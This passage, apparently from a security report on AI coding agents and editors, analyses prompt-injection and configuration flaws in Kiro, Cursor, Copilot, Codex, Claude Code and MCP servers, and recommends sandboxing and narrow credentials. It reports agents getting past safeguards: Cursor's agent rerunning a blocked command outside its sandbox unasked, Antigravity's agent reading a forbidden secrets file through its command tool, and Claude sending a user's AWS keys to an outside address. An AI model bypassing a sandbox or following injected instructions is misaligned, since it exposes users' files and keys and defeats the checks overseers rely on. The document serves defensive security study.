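The vendors of these products can fix such problems in different ways. A company that maintains its own version of the editor can change a default or remove a feature, as Cursor apparently did with schema downloads. An extension maker can't change the editor, so it has to restrict what its own agent may write. Microsoft can change VS Code for everyone who uses it directly, but companies with their own versions have to adopt the change themselves. These companies may also include a feature without its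 protection, as AWS did with the tasks file in Kiro.

Some of the affected products are not based on VS Code. Zed has its own code base, and Junie works in JetBrains' editors. These products were vulnerable because most professional editors let a project choose its tools, and the vendors had all given an agent permission to write the files that specify those tools.

### A file name and a registry in Kiro

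Marzouk warns that even file names can carry instructions to a model. Seven months before Intezer published its account of Kiro's MCP file, Mindgard found another way to misuse Kiro's features, starting with a file name. According to Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*, the company discovered the flaw on 11 December 2025 and reported it to the vendor the same day.

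Powers are packages that add tools and instructions to Kiro, which can fetch them from a registry. According to the entry's title, the attack combined instructions in a file name with a request to a Powers registry, which let data leave the machine. As with the schema download, the product contacts an outside address as part of a normal feature.

The usual way to stop a hostile name from altering a shell command is to pass the name separately from the command. Language models have no equivalent, but Kiro can still limit which registries it contacts and what it sends them.

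Mindgard's entry for this flaw does not list affected versions, a reply from AWS or a fix, so Kiro users cannot tell from it whether their version is safe.

### Browsers inside five coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web application, test its buttons or read documentation. Data can also leave through the browser. In late 2025, The Hacker News described an attack on Google Antigravity in which a web page could lead the model to collect credentials and code, then send them out by visiting an attacker's site.

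On 29 October 2026 the security company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, and called the pattern EMBRACE. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, explains the flaws using three rules that ordinary browsers enforce. A web page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. The vendors had relaxed some restrictions so that the AI could preview local projects or see a tab's contents, and one of the three rules failed in each product.

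| Product | Rule that failed | Reported by Forever Security | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page cannot run commands | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser sets the address shown | After the fix | Fixed in 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| Codex | A local file cannot read other files | 27 July | Not fixed |
| VS Code | A local file cannot read other files | 10 September | Not fixed; report declined |
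| Claude Desktop | A local file cannot read other files | 23 July | Not disclosed |

Cursor's browser let every web page put content directly into the agent's message box. In the researchers' test, a page displayed a harmless-looking set-up button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the user approved it by pressing Enter once. The command installed an npm package whose installation script opened the calculator.

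Cursor's sandbox blocked the command on the first attempt. The agent then ran it again without the sandbox, although the page had not told it to. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the attack's success depended on the model. A model should not be able to turn off a sandbox because it blocked a task. Cursor published no advisory and did not say which version contained the fix, so the most users can do is install the latest version.

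In Copilot's browser preview, a page could misreport its address. The address bar might then show the address of GitHub's login page while the user was looking at an attacker's copy, and the agent received the false address too. Like the approval prompts that named the wrong file, this gave users incorrect information as they were making a decision. GitHub found and fixed the flaw before Forever Security reported it.

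In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a page stored in a project could read files elsewhere on the computer and send them out if the user opened it in the embedded browser. The user only had to click a link that the assistant offered while setting up the project. In a test on their own machine, the researchers collected login keys, npm tokens and private documents. Until there is a fix, developers can open such pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts local files much more tightly.

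OpenAI had not replied to Forever Security, but it told The Register, a technology news site, that it knew about the problem and was working on a solution. Cornelißen found no fix for it in the release notes for Codex 0.166.0 or VS Code 1.144.0. Microsoft's release highlights in *Visual Studio Code 1.145* and *Visual Studio Code 1.146*, from 4 and 11 November, do not list one either, though vendors often leave security fixes out of such notes. Version 1.145 extended the embedded browser, which can now load pages through a remote computer where an agent is working.

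Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because the user has to trust the project first. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that an AI tool is unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the prompt gives no protection. The claim that it gives no protection is too strong, since a developer can still read a suspicious project in VS Code's Restricted Mode. Forever Security also sells software that monitors AI agents, so it benefits when people distrust built-in protections.

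A trusted project has other ways to read private files, but VS Code and Claude Desktop both try to confine local pages to the project folder even after the user has trusted it. Neither this limit nor Claude Code's second prompt about an edit would have a purpose if trusting the folder were enough to permit these actions. Anthropic's decisions also conflict, because it accepted a report of the same problem from another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever Security's.

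### Whether "Secure for AI" adds anything

Marzouk blames the IDEsaster flaws on vendors that "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model". Marzouk argues that these vendors assumed the editor's features were safe because they had been there for years. Marzouk proposes a principle called "Secure for AI", which says that products should be secure by design and by default, and that their makers should consider how someone could abuse the AI components over time.

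Ordinary threat modelling already covers this. A team lists the data that enters a product, asks who controls it and what it can cause, and repeats the exercise when the design changes. Only the developer and any colleagues used to control the data that entered the schema download. Once an agent can write JSON files, anyone whose text the agent reads may control that data too. The download feature has not changed, but a team that repeated the exercise would have seen the risk. The underlying problem is what Norm Hardy called the "confused deputy" in 1988, a program tricked into misusing its rights by someone who lacks them.

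Most of Marzouk's advice to developers is standard security practice: giving tools as few permissions as possible, running commands in a sandbox, and testing for path errors, data leaks and command injection. The two recommendations specific to language models are to reduce the ways a stranger's text can reach the model and to strengthen the system prompt, which contains the maker's standing instructions. A stronger system prompt can make attacks less frequent, but it cannot guarantee that the model will refuse.

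The principle is most useful as a reminder to review every existing feature again when an agent is added, even if the feature's code hasn't changed. Vendors evidently needed this reminder, since every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable. Marzouk also applies the principle beyond editors, to findings by the security company Aikido about agents connected to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a repository. There too, a stranger's text could lead a model to misuse tools that existed before the agent was added.

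"Secure for AI" includes no method for finding the dangerous features or for knowing when a team has found them all. A large editor has many settings, and its extensions add more. Cursor protected one settings file and then had to protect another that could hold the same settings. A team could more practically start with the files the agent may write, check which programs read each one, and require approval wherever the answer is unknown.

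The browser flaws fit Marzouk's explanation only in part. Schema downloads became dangerous because vendors left an old feature unchanged, but in the browsers vendors created the danger by removing restrictions that had worked. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concluded that poor isolation in standalone browsers with AI agents had brought back types of attack that web developers had spent years learning to prevent. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, once the user had opened the page, its own code read the files without having to mislead a model at that point. Reviewers who knew nothing about prompt injection could have caught this in a conventional review of the browser changes.

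## What the cases share and where they differ

In six of the seven cases, an attacker could run code on the developer's machine. The exception is the AWS API MCP Server, whose flaw only exposed files. The table compares the main flaw or group of flaws in each case.

| Case | Boundary crossed | Missing check | Misled model needed? | User's trust or approval | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
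| Kiro and Amazon Q Developer: projects that ran code | Project data and programs | Consent before starting a program | No | Kiro (CVE-2026-4295): none. Amazon Q: trust in the folder, according to AWS | Code ran with the developer's permissions | Kiro: not disclosed. Amazon Q: approval prompt for MCP servers |
| Git settings in seven agents | Project data and programs | Waiting for trust, or overriding the settings, before calling Git | No | Usually none | Code ran outside the sandbox | Later calls or filtered settings; four flaws open on 1 September 2026 |
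| Kiro's agent and its own settings | The agent's work and the settings that govern it | Approval before writing to sensitive files | Yes | An ordinary request to the agent | Code ran at once or when the folder reopened | Approval prompt, then outright refusal for Kiro's own settings |
| Filesystem server | Files inside and outside the allowed folders | Correct comparison of canonical paths | Not in the demonstration; probably yes for a remote attacker | The user had chosen the allowed folders | Private files exposed; code ran at the next login | Correct comparison and safer write operations |
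| AWS API MCP Server | Files inside and outside the allowed folder | Applying the file setting to a second notation | Local server: yes, for a stranger. Hosted service: no | The user may have forbidden all file access | Private files exposed | New version; method not disclosed |
| Approval prompts in six assistants | Files inside and outside the workspace | Resolving links before asking and writing | Yes | Three products: approval of the wrong file. Three: no answer before the write | Lasting access to the machine | Four products now check links; two had no fix on 8 July 2026 |
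| Ordinary editor features | Project data and programs | Control over files that the agent writes and the editor acts on | Yes, except in some embedded browsers | Trust in the folder, often with automatic approval of edits | Data left the machine or a program started | Changed defaults, more protected files, or only a warning |

Wherever an attack needed a misled model, the boundary between text and instructions failed as well.

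Amazon may have made a second repair to Amazon Q by restricting which environment variables MCP servers can access. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository could steal your AWS* reports the restriction, but neither AWS nor Wiz mentions it, so developers should not rely on it.

### Flaws that do not need a misled model

If the models had never followed instructions in untrusted text, the attacks on Kiro's settings would have failed, and so would most of those that used editor features. But Kiro and Amazon Q would still have run programs from a newly opened project, and the command-line agents would still have started whatever program the Git settings named, because ordinary code started these programs without a request from the model.

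Enyioha's *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs* gives two more examples from research by Mindgard. Codex confined its agent's commands to a sandbox but started a project's MCP servers as separate processes outside it. In Gemini CLI, a project setting could start a program before the trust prompt appeared, and the program kept running even if the user declined.

Better trust prompts would not stop the attacks that mislead a model. Enyioha points out that Mindgard's attack on Kiro, which used a folder's name, worked whether or not the user had trusted the workspace, because the model received the name along with other information about the project.

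The case of the six assistants would be harder for the imaginary model, because the harmful edit looked like part of the set-up work the user had requested. Resolving the link would stop the attack without the model having to judge the author's intentions.

An outside attacker would normally have to trick a model into making the request to either of the two MCP servers, but the faulty check was in the servers' ordinary code. A model that is harder to trick makes such a request less likely, while a correct check blocks it regardless of who sends it.

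The repairs also differ in how well a vendor can test them. A path check returns the same result each time for the same files, whereas prompt injection detection is probabilistic, as Maloyan and Namiot point out.

### Four explanations for why the flaws recur

Most of the missing checks are ones that security specialists have known about for decades. AWS's July digest, *ICYMI* (2026), names weak input validation in tools that work with AI agents as a common theme in that month's bulletins. The HealthLake MCP server, which gives assistants access to health records, delivers long results in pages. Affected versions did not check that the next page's address belonged to the expected service. A crafted address could therefore send temporary AWS credentials to an attacker, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-15643* (2026).

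Another AWS server lets assistants scan code for security problems. A value meant to name a version of the code could act as a command-line option. thenote.app's *AWS Latest Bulletins 中文*, a Chinese copy of AWS's bulletin feed, explains that an attacker could use this to create or overwrite files despite the server's workspace limits. In Kiro's folder-name flaw, a program also treated a name as part of a command.

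This explanation fits five of the seven cases, all except Kiro's settings and the editor features. It describes the form of the flaws more than their cause, because the catalogue of flaw types is very broad. stack.watch's *Kiro Ide Aws Kiro Ide* lists even the flaw in Kiro's file tool under a conventional heading, incorrect permission assignment.

One possible cause is that AI now writes much of the new code. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, examined more than 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories and found signs of AI involvement in the code of at least 20%. This does not show that AI introduced the flaws. Human programmers also make these mistakes, as in 2021, when several editors ran Git too early.

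**Shared editors and protocols.** Git, VS Code and MCP each gave several products the same weak point, which mainly explains how quickly one discovery leads to others. Sharing is probably not the main cause of the failures, because products not built on VS Code were affected too. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* lists Zed, Junie, Gemini CLI and Claude Code among those affected. Sharing also does not explain the Filesystem server's path errors.

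Some fixes blocked one route to a flaw and left others open. Claude Code is the clearest example, because Anthropic made one Git call wait for the trust prompt but let five others run before it. Cursor protected one settings file and then had to protect a workspace file that could hold the same settings. Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes a similar gap in Google Antigravity, where the agent could not open a file of secrets with its file-reading tool and used its command tool instead.

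Similar bulletins do not always mean that an earlier repair was too narrow. AWS published two bulletins within five days on the read-only check in its PostgreSQL server, but it lists the same release, 1.1.7, as the fix for both flaws. The three bulletins on the AWS API MCP Server in 2026 concerned three different checks. Narrow repairs explain why some flaws returned, but not why they first appeared.

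**Some agents write files that older programs treat as settings.** This pattern accounts for the two cases that the older flaw types do not fit well, Kiro's settings and the editor features. It also describes the last step in two other cases, where a link let the agent write a shell start-up file or a macOS launch agent. It does not apply to the Git settings or the newly opened projects, because the attacker wrote the harmful file in advance.

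One example is CVE-2026-89332, a Kiro flaw published in September 2026. According to stack.watch, text in a project could lead the agent to change the workspace settings, including the address Kiro used to request its registry of Powers (add-on packages). When the user opened the Powers panel, Kiro sent workspace data to the attacker's address. Version 0.8.135 fixes the flaw, and users who opened a project in an earlier version should replace any credentials in that project. This appears to be the flaw that Mindgard reported in December 2025, though Mindgard's entry gave no fixed version.

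An agent can sometimes turn off a protection even when the setting isn't stored in a file. Strands Agents, an AWS toolkit for building agents, has a tool that hides secret values by default. thenote.app reports that the model could turn this off by changing an input to the tool, so a stranger's text could lead the model to reveal cloud credentials without the operator's consent.

All seven cases stem from old types of flaws, settings written by the agent, or both. Shared components help explain why the flaws spread, and narrow fixes help explain why they came back.

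### What AWS's bulletins can show

AWS published at least 24 bulletins on Kiro, Amazon Q Developer and its MCP servers between January and October 2026, compared with at least two in 2025. The figures below are minimum counts of bulletins, some of which cover two flaws.

| Period in 2026 | Kiro | Amazon Q Developer | MCP servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| April–June | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
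| July–September | 1 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| October | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | 15 | 24 |

The apparent twelvefold increase came as AWS published far more bulletins on all its products. Feeder's *Latest Bulletins*, another copy of AWS's feed, shows number 32 as the last bulletin of 2025. By 29 October 2026 the numbering had reached 156, according to thenote.app. In July alone AWS published 21, about two-thirds of the 2025 total. CVEs for Amazon products rose at a similar rate, from 46 in 2025 to 233 in 2026, according to stack.watch.

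The numbering gives only a rough count. For example, Feeder's *Security Bulletins* lists one flaw under both 041 and 042. If the numbering is taken at face value, the share of bulletins about these AI tools rose from about 6% to 15%. But the 2025 share is based on two bulletins, and Kiro did not exist until July of that year.

Eleven of the 24 bulletins concern MCP servers and appeared between July and September. They cover ten servers, from databases to health records. The cluster may mean that someone was checking AWS's servers one by one, although AWS has not said so. If so, the rise would partly reflect a more thorough search.

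The total also includes flaws unlike the seven cases. AWS (2026) describes one in which other users of the same computer could read Kiro's saved login token. Another, in the open-source personal agent Kiro Crew, was a trust-boundary failure that did not involve a project folder. In certain non-default set-ups, members of an authorised WhatsApp group could give instructions to someone else's agent session, which carried them out on the operator's machine. thenote.app adds that the audit log then named the operator as the source of the instructions.

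Vulnerability databases do not provide a more reliable count. AWS's bulletins and Amazon's CVE records cover at least seven flaws in the Kiro editor in 2026, but stack.watch lists only three, with an average severity of 6.6. *AWS Kiro IDE Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects CVE records, lists four, with an average of 8.4. With so few flaws, the average depends heavily on which ones are included.

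Databases can also attribute a flaw to the wrong company. cvefeed.io's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) calls the affected program an Amazon Web Services MCP server, but exploit-intel.com's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) attributes it to an independent developer's project named aws-mcp-server. A search by product name would add the flaw to Amazon's total.

### Thirty-seven flaws and 73% of platforms

Mindgard's figure of 37 flaws in more than 15 tools comes from a talk by its researcher Piotr Ryciak at the [un]prompted conference in March 2026. Enyioha, who works on the affected tool OpenCode, reports that the researchers sorted the flaws into 25 patterns. According to Mindgard's page about the talk, which does not give the total, vendors had fixed some of the problems and were still working on others.

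The total of 37 depends on what counts as one flaw. Enyioha writes that Mindgard found nine ways for a changed project to keep its earlier approval in Claude Code alone. If each is counted separately, they make up almost a quarter of the total, although a single general fix might stop several. Vendors that do not treat this continued trust as a vulnerability would also count fewer flaws. The figure is good evidence that the problems were widespread among the tools Mindgard chose to examine, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are in coding tools in general.

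Maloyan and Namiot describe four trust boundaries: between the user and outside content, between the agent and its tools, between one tool and another, and between sessions. They then claim that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one trust boundary. This claim is weaker because they do not list the platforms or define what counts as a failure.

Their paper rates five products, so 73% cannot be a share of those five. The smallest group that could give 73% after rounding has 11 members, since 8 out of 11 is 72.7%. The researchers also state that they took their success rates from earlier studies and did not independently replicate them. One of their main sources is IDEsaster, in which every tested product was vulnerable.

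If no language model can reliably tell instructions from data, as the paper argues, then every platform fails to enforce the boundary between the user and outside content, and the share should be 100% rather than 73%. The researchers must have used a more lenient standard.

Other details in the paper also call for caution. The abstract mentions 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while the introduction mentions 31 and 12. The paper attributes more than 30 CVEs to IDEsaster, which reported more than 30 flaws but only 24 CVEs. It also says CVE-2025-49150 in Cursor allows code execution through MCP, but Cursor's record describes a data leak through schema downloads. The paper is useful as a survey of attack types, but the 73% is not suitable to cite as a measured rate.

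### Why CVE counts do not rank vendors

Many vendors assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. For example, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11931* (2026) lists Amazon as the source of the record for Kiro's readable login token. A vendor that considers a report invalid will usually not assign a number, although the researcher can sometimes get one from another body.

The Git flaws show how CVE counts can mislead when used to compare products. OpenAI fixed Codex and published three CVEs. xAI published none for Grok Build, which was still vulnerable when the researchers retested it. Judged by CVE counts alone, Codex would look less secure than Grok Build.

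Companies also differed over approvals that remained valid after a project changed. Cursor's version received a CVE, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closed similar reports without one. Enyioha considers both positions defensible, depending on the threat model, but thinks users should not have to check every downloaded change themselves. The companies also disagreed about whether a user's click on an approval prompt was sufficient consent, and this affected which products received a CVE.

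A vendor's disclosure practice can change over time. Rehberger found that Amazon Q could run commands without the developer's consent. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* compares this with the GitHub Copilot flaw that let the agent approve its own actions. The impact was the same, but Microsoft issued a CVE and AWS did not. Embrace The Red also reports that AWS fixed a leak of secrets in Amazon Q without an advisory or a CVE, although a similar flaw in Claude Code had received a CVE. AWS did not describe these Amazon Q problems in a bulletin until October 2025.

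In October 2026, by contrast, AWS published a CVE for its hosted MCP server, where customers had nothing to install. Fuller disclosure may therefore explain part of the increase in AWS's CVE count. However, AWS declined to issue a CVE for Intezer's finding in Kiro, so the change is not complete. AWS's *Security Bulletins* distinguishes bulletins that require attention from informational ones, but users cannot tell from this which flaws will receive a CVE.

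Uneven research attention also distorts the counts. Rehberger tested Kiro on the day of its release, and several security companies examined it in the following months. Many of AWS's MCP servers are open source, so anyone can search their code. A product with no published flaws may be secure or may not have been tested.

Automated searches will probably widen these differences. In their study of MCP servers, Oliveira and Fiser found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities AI identified were exploitable, so a count of unchecked findings would overstate the number of exploitable vulnerabilities by a factor of about 24.

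Dates and duplicates cause smaller errors. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, gives December 2025 as the report date for the apparent Kiro Powers flaw, but the flaw's CVE dates from September 2026. Someone comparing the two years could count the flaw in either year, and someone combining the databases could count it twice.

### Attacks outside tests

Attackers have targeted coding tools, but most known incidents do not involve the flaws in the table. In July 2025, someone used an access token to add malicious code to the public repository of the Amazon Q extension for VS Code. The code reached users in version 1.84.0, but AWS (2025) found that a syntax error had kept it from running. AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. Even a perfect trust prompt for project folders would not have helped, because the attacker had compromised the product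 itself.

The attacks in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to trust a project more closely resemble the Kiro and Amazon Q cases. Both these attacks and the malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks used features that worked as designed. The incidents show that criminals know project files can start programs, but not that they have exploited any CVE discussed here.

Kodem's *State of AI Code Editor Security 2026* (2026) states more broadly that attackers are already exploiting AI code editors in production. Its evidence combines real incidents with attack patterns that researchers can reproduce, but the reproducible patterns do not show that anyone has carried out an attack. Kodem sells security products and took part in the research on Kiro's MCP configuration file.

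Official records contain little evidence of exploitation. CISA's entries for several of the flaws, including CVE-2026-4295 in Kiro, list exploitation as "none". *AWS Kiro IDE Vulnerabilities* reports that none of the four Kiro flaws it covers was in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws or had a known public exploit.

The predicted chance of exploitation is also low for CVE-2026-10591, the flaw in the file tool of AWS's Kiro. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gave it a 0.42% chance, or about 1 in 240, of being exploited in the next 30 days, despite its severity score of 8.8.

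Such records depend on someone detecting an attack and identifying its cause, which is difficult here. A program started from a project folder runs under the developer's account and may be hard to distinguish from normal work. If it steals a cloud key, the company may notice the misuse weeks later without connecting it to a folder that someone opened.

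## What repairs and isolation prevent

Each repair in the seven cases blocks an attack that someone has already found. A tool can wait to run Git until the user trusts the folder, compare canonical paths, refuse a request when a check fails, or ask for approval again when an approved file changes. These repairs work against the attacks they were designed for, but a coding tool needs many such checks, and its developers have to get all of them right. Isolation limits the damage when a check is missing or wrong, because it keeps most of the user's files and keys out of the agent's reach.

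More resistant models help, but they do not remove the need for limits on what an agent can access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker. The model offers even less protection when the harmful request comes from the user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary set-up steps, asked it to send the employee's AWS keys to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Blocking access to either the keys or the address would have stopped the theft regardless of the model's response.

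### Four ways to confine an agent

An operating-system sandbox runs a program on the developer's ordinary system, which blocks any operation the sandbox's rules forbid. The rules also apply to every process the program starts. A container gives a program its own set of files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and it gives the strongest separation, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. A developer can also run the agent under a second user account and rely on the permissions that keep people's files apart on a shared computer.

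| Method | Files | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Its own files, plus any that other accounts may open | Usually unchanged | Cannot open keys reserved for the developer's account |
| Operating-system sandbox | Depends on the rules; often reads widely but writes only in the project | Often blocked or limited to listed sites | Often readable unless a rule hides them |
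| Container | Its own files and any folders the user shares | Usually open unless the user adds a firewall | Only those the user passes in or shares |
| Virtual machine | Its own disk and any folders the user shares | Usually open unless the user adds a firewall | Only those the user passes in or shares |

The protection also depends on which parts of the agent are isolated. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic states that hooks, local MCP servers and language servers run outside it with the user's full access, so it would not contain a program named in an MCP configuration file. The programs in the Git cases also ran outside the agents' sandboxes, because the harness called Git itself. A container or VM around the whole agent would have confined both kinds of program. Anthropic also offers a separate tool, in beta, that puts the entire Claude Code process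 inside an operating-system sandbox.

### The same program in three environments

Suppose the temperature library's MCP configuration file names a stranger's program as the documentation server, and a flaw in the agent starts it without asking Ana. She might be running the agent in one of three places:

- her main account
- a container that shares the project folder and holds her key for the model service
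- a disposable VM with a copy of the project and no credentials, where a proxy (a program that relays network requests) adds the key outside the VM

The whole agent runs inside the container or VM, which shares nothing else with Ana's computer and has no firewall.

| What the program could reach | Main account | Container | Disposable VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature library | The original | The original | A copy |
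| Ana's other projects and documents | All that her account can open | None | None |
| Passwords and keys | All that her account can open | The key for the model service | None |
| Start-up files | Ana's own | The container's | The VM's |
| Internet and company network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What could remain afterwards | A program that starts at every login | Changes to the project | Nothing, once Ana deletes the VM |

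To escape the container or VM, the program would have to exploit another flaw, for example in the kernel or in the software that runs the VM.

The container protects Ana's login keys and other work but not the project. The VM also protects the original project, although the program could still send the copy to an attacker. That would hardly matter for an open-source library, but it would for a company's private code. The program could also use the model service through the proxy at Ana's expense while the VM runs, but it could not steal the key.

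### Files that trusted programs read later

A program in the container could add a task to the project's editor settings. If Ana later opens the shared folder in the editor on her main account, where she has already trusted it, the editor may run that task with all her permissions, even though the program itself never left the container. The same can happen with the VM if Ana copies the changed folder back.

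*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported weaknesses in the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Most of these weaknesses depended on a trusted program outside the sandbox acting on something the agent had written.

Ana can reduce this risk by bringing back only the changes she wants, as an ordinary code change that she reviews first. She should look at the settings files, build scripts and tests as well as the new kelvin function, and run the tests in the VM before she runs them anywhere else. She could still miss something, as Mindgard argued about configuration changes hidden among many others. If the agent only has to explain the code, she can share the folder as read-only and avoid the problem.

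### Protected settings

A sandbox can also block writes to the files that outside programs are most likely to act on. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes how Cursor's sandbox blocks writes to the editor settings folder, workspace files, Git's settings and hooks, and most of Cursor's own settings. Several attacks in earlier sections relied on these files. Cursor leaves its rule files writable, so a misled agent could presumably still leave instructions there for a later session.

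Anthropic's beta tool blocks writes to a similar list of files. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it draws up the list at startup, so the list does not cover projects that the agent downloads or creates during the session. Anthropic advises users to review such files after the agent has worked unattended.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

*Sandboxing coding agents* (Lee, 2026) describes giving each sandbox a GitHub token that works for only the chosen repository and expires on a set date. The agent signs its changes with a separate key that cannot log in to GitHub. Someone who stole the token could alter that one repository until the token expired, whereas Lee's normal login would give them access to every repository in the account. Lee advises against using one GitHub login for all sandboxes, as the sandbox product's documentation suggests.

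An early expiry date helps if someone steals a token and tries to use it later. It does little against a program that uses the token immediately, so limiting the token to one repository matters more in that case.

The agent can also work without holding the real credential. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the VM keeps the user's GitHub token and issues a more limited credential for use inside the VM. *268 posts tagged “coding-agents”* (Willison, 2026) describes a version for developers' own machines, in which the agent's code runs in a sandbox and a proxy replaces credentials in its outgoing requests.

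Claude Code's sandbox can hide chosen key files and environment variables from shell commands, but not from MCP servers like the one in Wiz's test of Amazon Q.

### Limits on outgoing connections

A program that can read a key but cannot contact the attacker cannot send it to them directly. Many sandboxes therefore allow connections only to listed sites. The list has to be short and specific, because many legitimate sites accept uploads from strangers.

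Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a VM with a network filter that allows only listed sites. In one attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to Anthropic's API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the API was on the list, since Cowork cannot work without it. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the VM's own session token. The company now treats listing a site as permission to use everything the site can do.

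Vendor-supplied lists have the same problem. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) reports that Cursor's default list included sites where anyone can publish content, so an attacker could use them to send and receive data.

### Advice from the NSA and NCC Group

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), written mainly for organisations, recommends treating every action by an MCP tool as potentially high-risk. The NSA advises organisations to isolate each tool with the operating system's security features, explicitly deny it any files and networks it does not need, and send outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only specific addresses and types of request. It also advises them to log each tool call with its exact inputs, keep a list of all MCP servers and their versions, and choose servers that are still maintained.

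The guidance criticises weak approval because a server that a user has approved can often change what it does or which data it reads without a new prompt. This is similar to the project files that stayed approved after their contents changed. The guidance also notes that the MCP specification does not require access tokens to expire.

For private data, the NSA prefers MCP servers on the organisation's own machines, while AWS recommends its hosted service over the local AWS API MCP Server. A local server keeps data off other companies' computers, but it normally runs with the developer's permissions. A hosted server cannot open the developer's files, but its operator can change it after the user has approved it. A local server inside a sandbox is the better choice for private data because it keeps the data on the organisation's machines and restricts what the server can access.

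Plaskett's paper, which the security company NCC Group published in July 2026, examines the controls in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as of May, but does not cover MCP servers. All three protect their settings files from the agent, but their sandboxes differ by product and operating system. Plaskett concludes that the model's refusals are not a hard security boundary, and that the harness should be designed on the assumption that the model may attempt something dangerous.

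The paper also divides responsibility between users and vendors. Users are responsible for the environment in which they run the agent and for harmful settings in a folder they chose to trust. Vendors are responsible for anything that runs before the user grants trust, for files outside the workspace, and for making sandboxes and network limits work. By that standard, the misleading links that Wiz reported were the responsibility of the vendors, including Anthropic, because the links led outside the workspace.

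Both documents rest on known flaws and established security practice. Neither measures how far its advice reduces successful attacks.

### Costs in convenience and attention

According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, close to the 97.1% reported for Kiro CLI. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often.

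A sandbox can reduce approval fatigue, because a tool has less reason to ask about a command that can do little harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures count different things, come from companies describing their own products, and measure convenience rather than how many attacks were prevented.

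The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode also reduces permission prompts. Anthropic says it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, where the agent goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore describes it as an addition to a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

Sandboxes also break some ordinary work, since build and test commands often need unexpected permissions. Cursor's agents kept repeating blocked commands until the developers changed the error messages to name the restriction. Claude Code can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user approves, which brings back the risk of careless approval. Users can turn off these retries. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but users can change this setting.

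Stronger isolation can make tools slower, less reliable and harder to monitor. Cursor's developers rejected VMs on macOS because of slow starts and memory use, and containers because they run only Linux programs. In Cowork, any failure during VM startup made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent outside the VM and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because they kept breaking, so the VM no longer confines them. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the VM. Anthropic lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

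For an individual, the main drawback is the setup. Lee calls it a lot of work but has to do most of it only once per project. After setup, the agent in Lee's test changed a file and submitted the change for review in 30 seconds without asking for permission.

### What developers, organisations and vendors can do

A developer can match the isolation to the project. A disposable VM or a cloud session without valuable credentials suits a stranger's code, such as a coding test from an unknown recruiter. For everyday work on a familiar project, a sandbox with retries turned off and a token for one repository may be enough. Some isolation products work with several agents, so a developer doesn't have to learn a new system for each. Docker lists Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Kiro among the agents its sandboxes support. On Windows, Claude Code's built-in sandbox requires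 WSL2, a Linux environment.

An organisation can make some of these choices for everyone. It can require Claude Code's command sandbox through centrally managed settings that developers cannot loosen. It can also put a container definition in each repository, but developers can still start the agent outside the container unless the company's device management prevents it. The organisation also controls how long credentials last and where its network allows connections. Before buying a tool, it can ask the questions Cohen and colleagues suggest, including which files the agent can write, which outside programs trust those files, and which commands run without approval.

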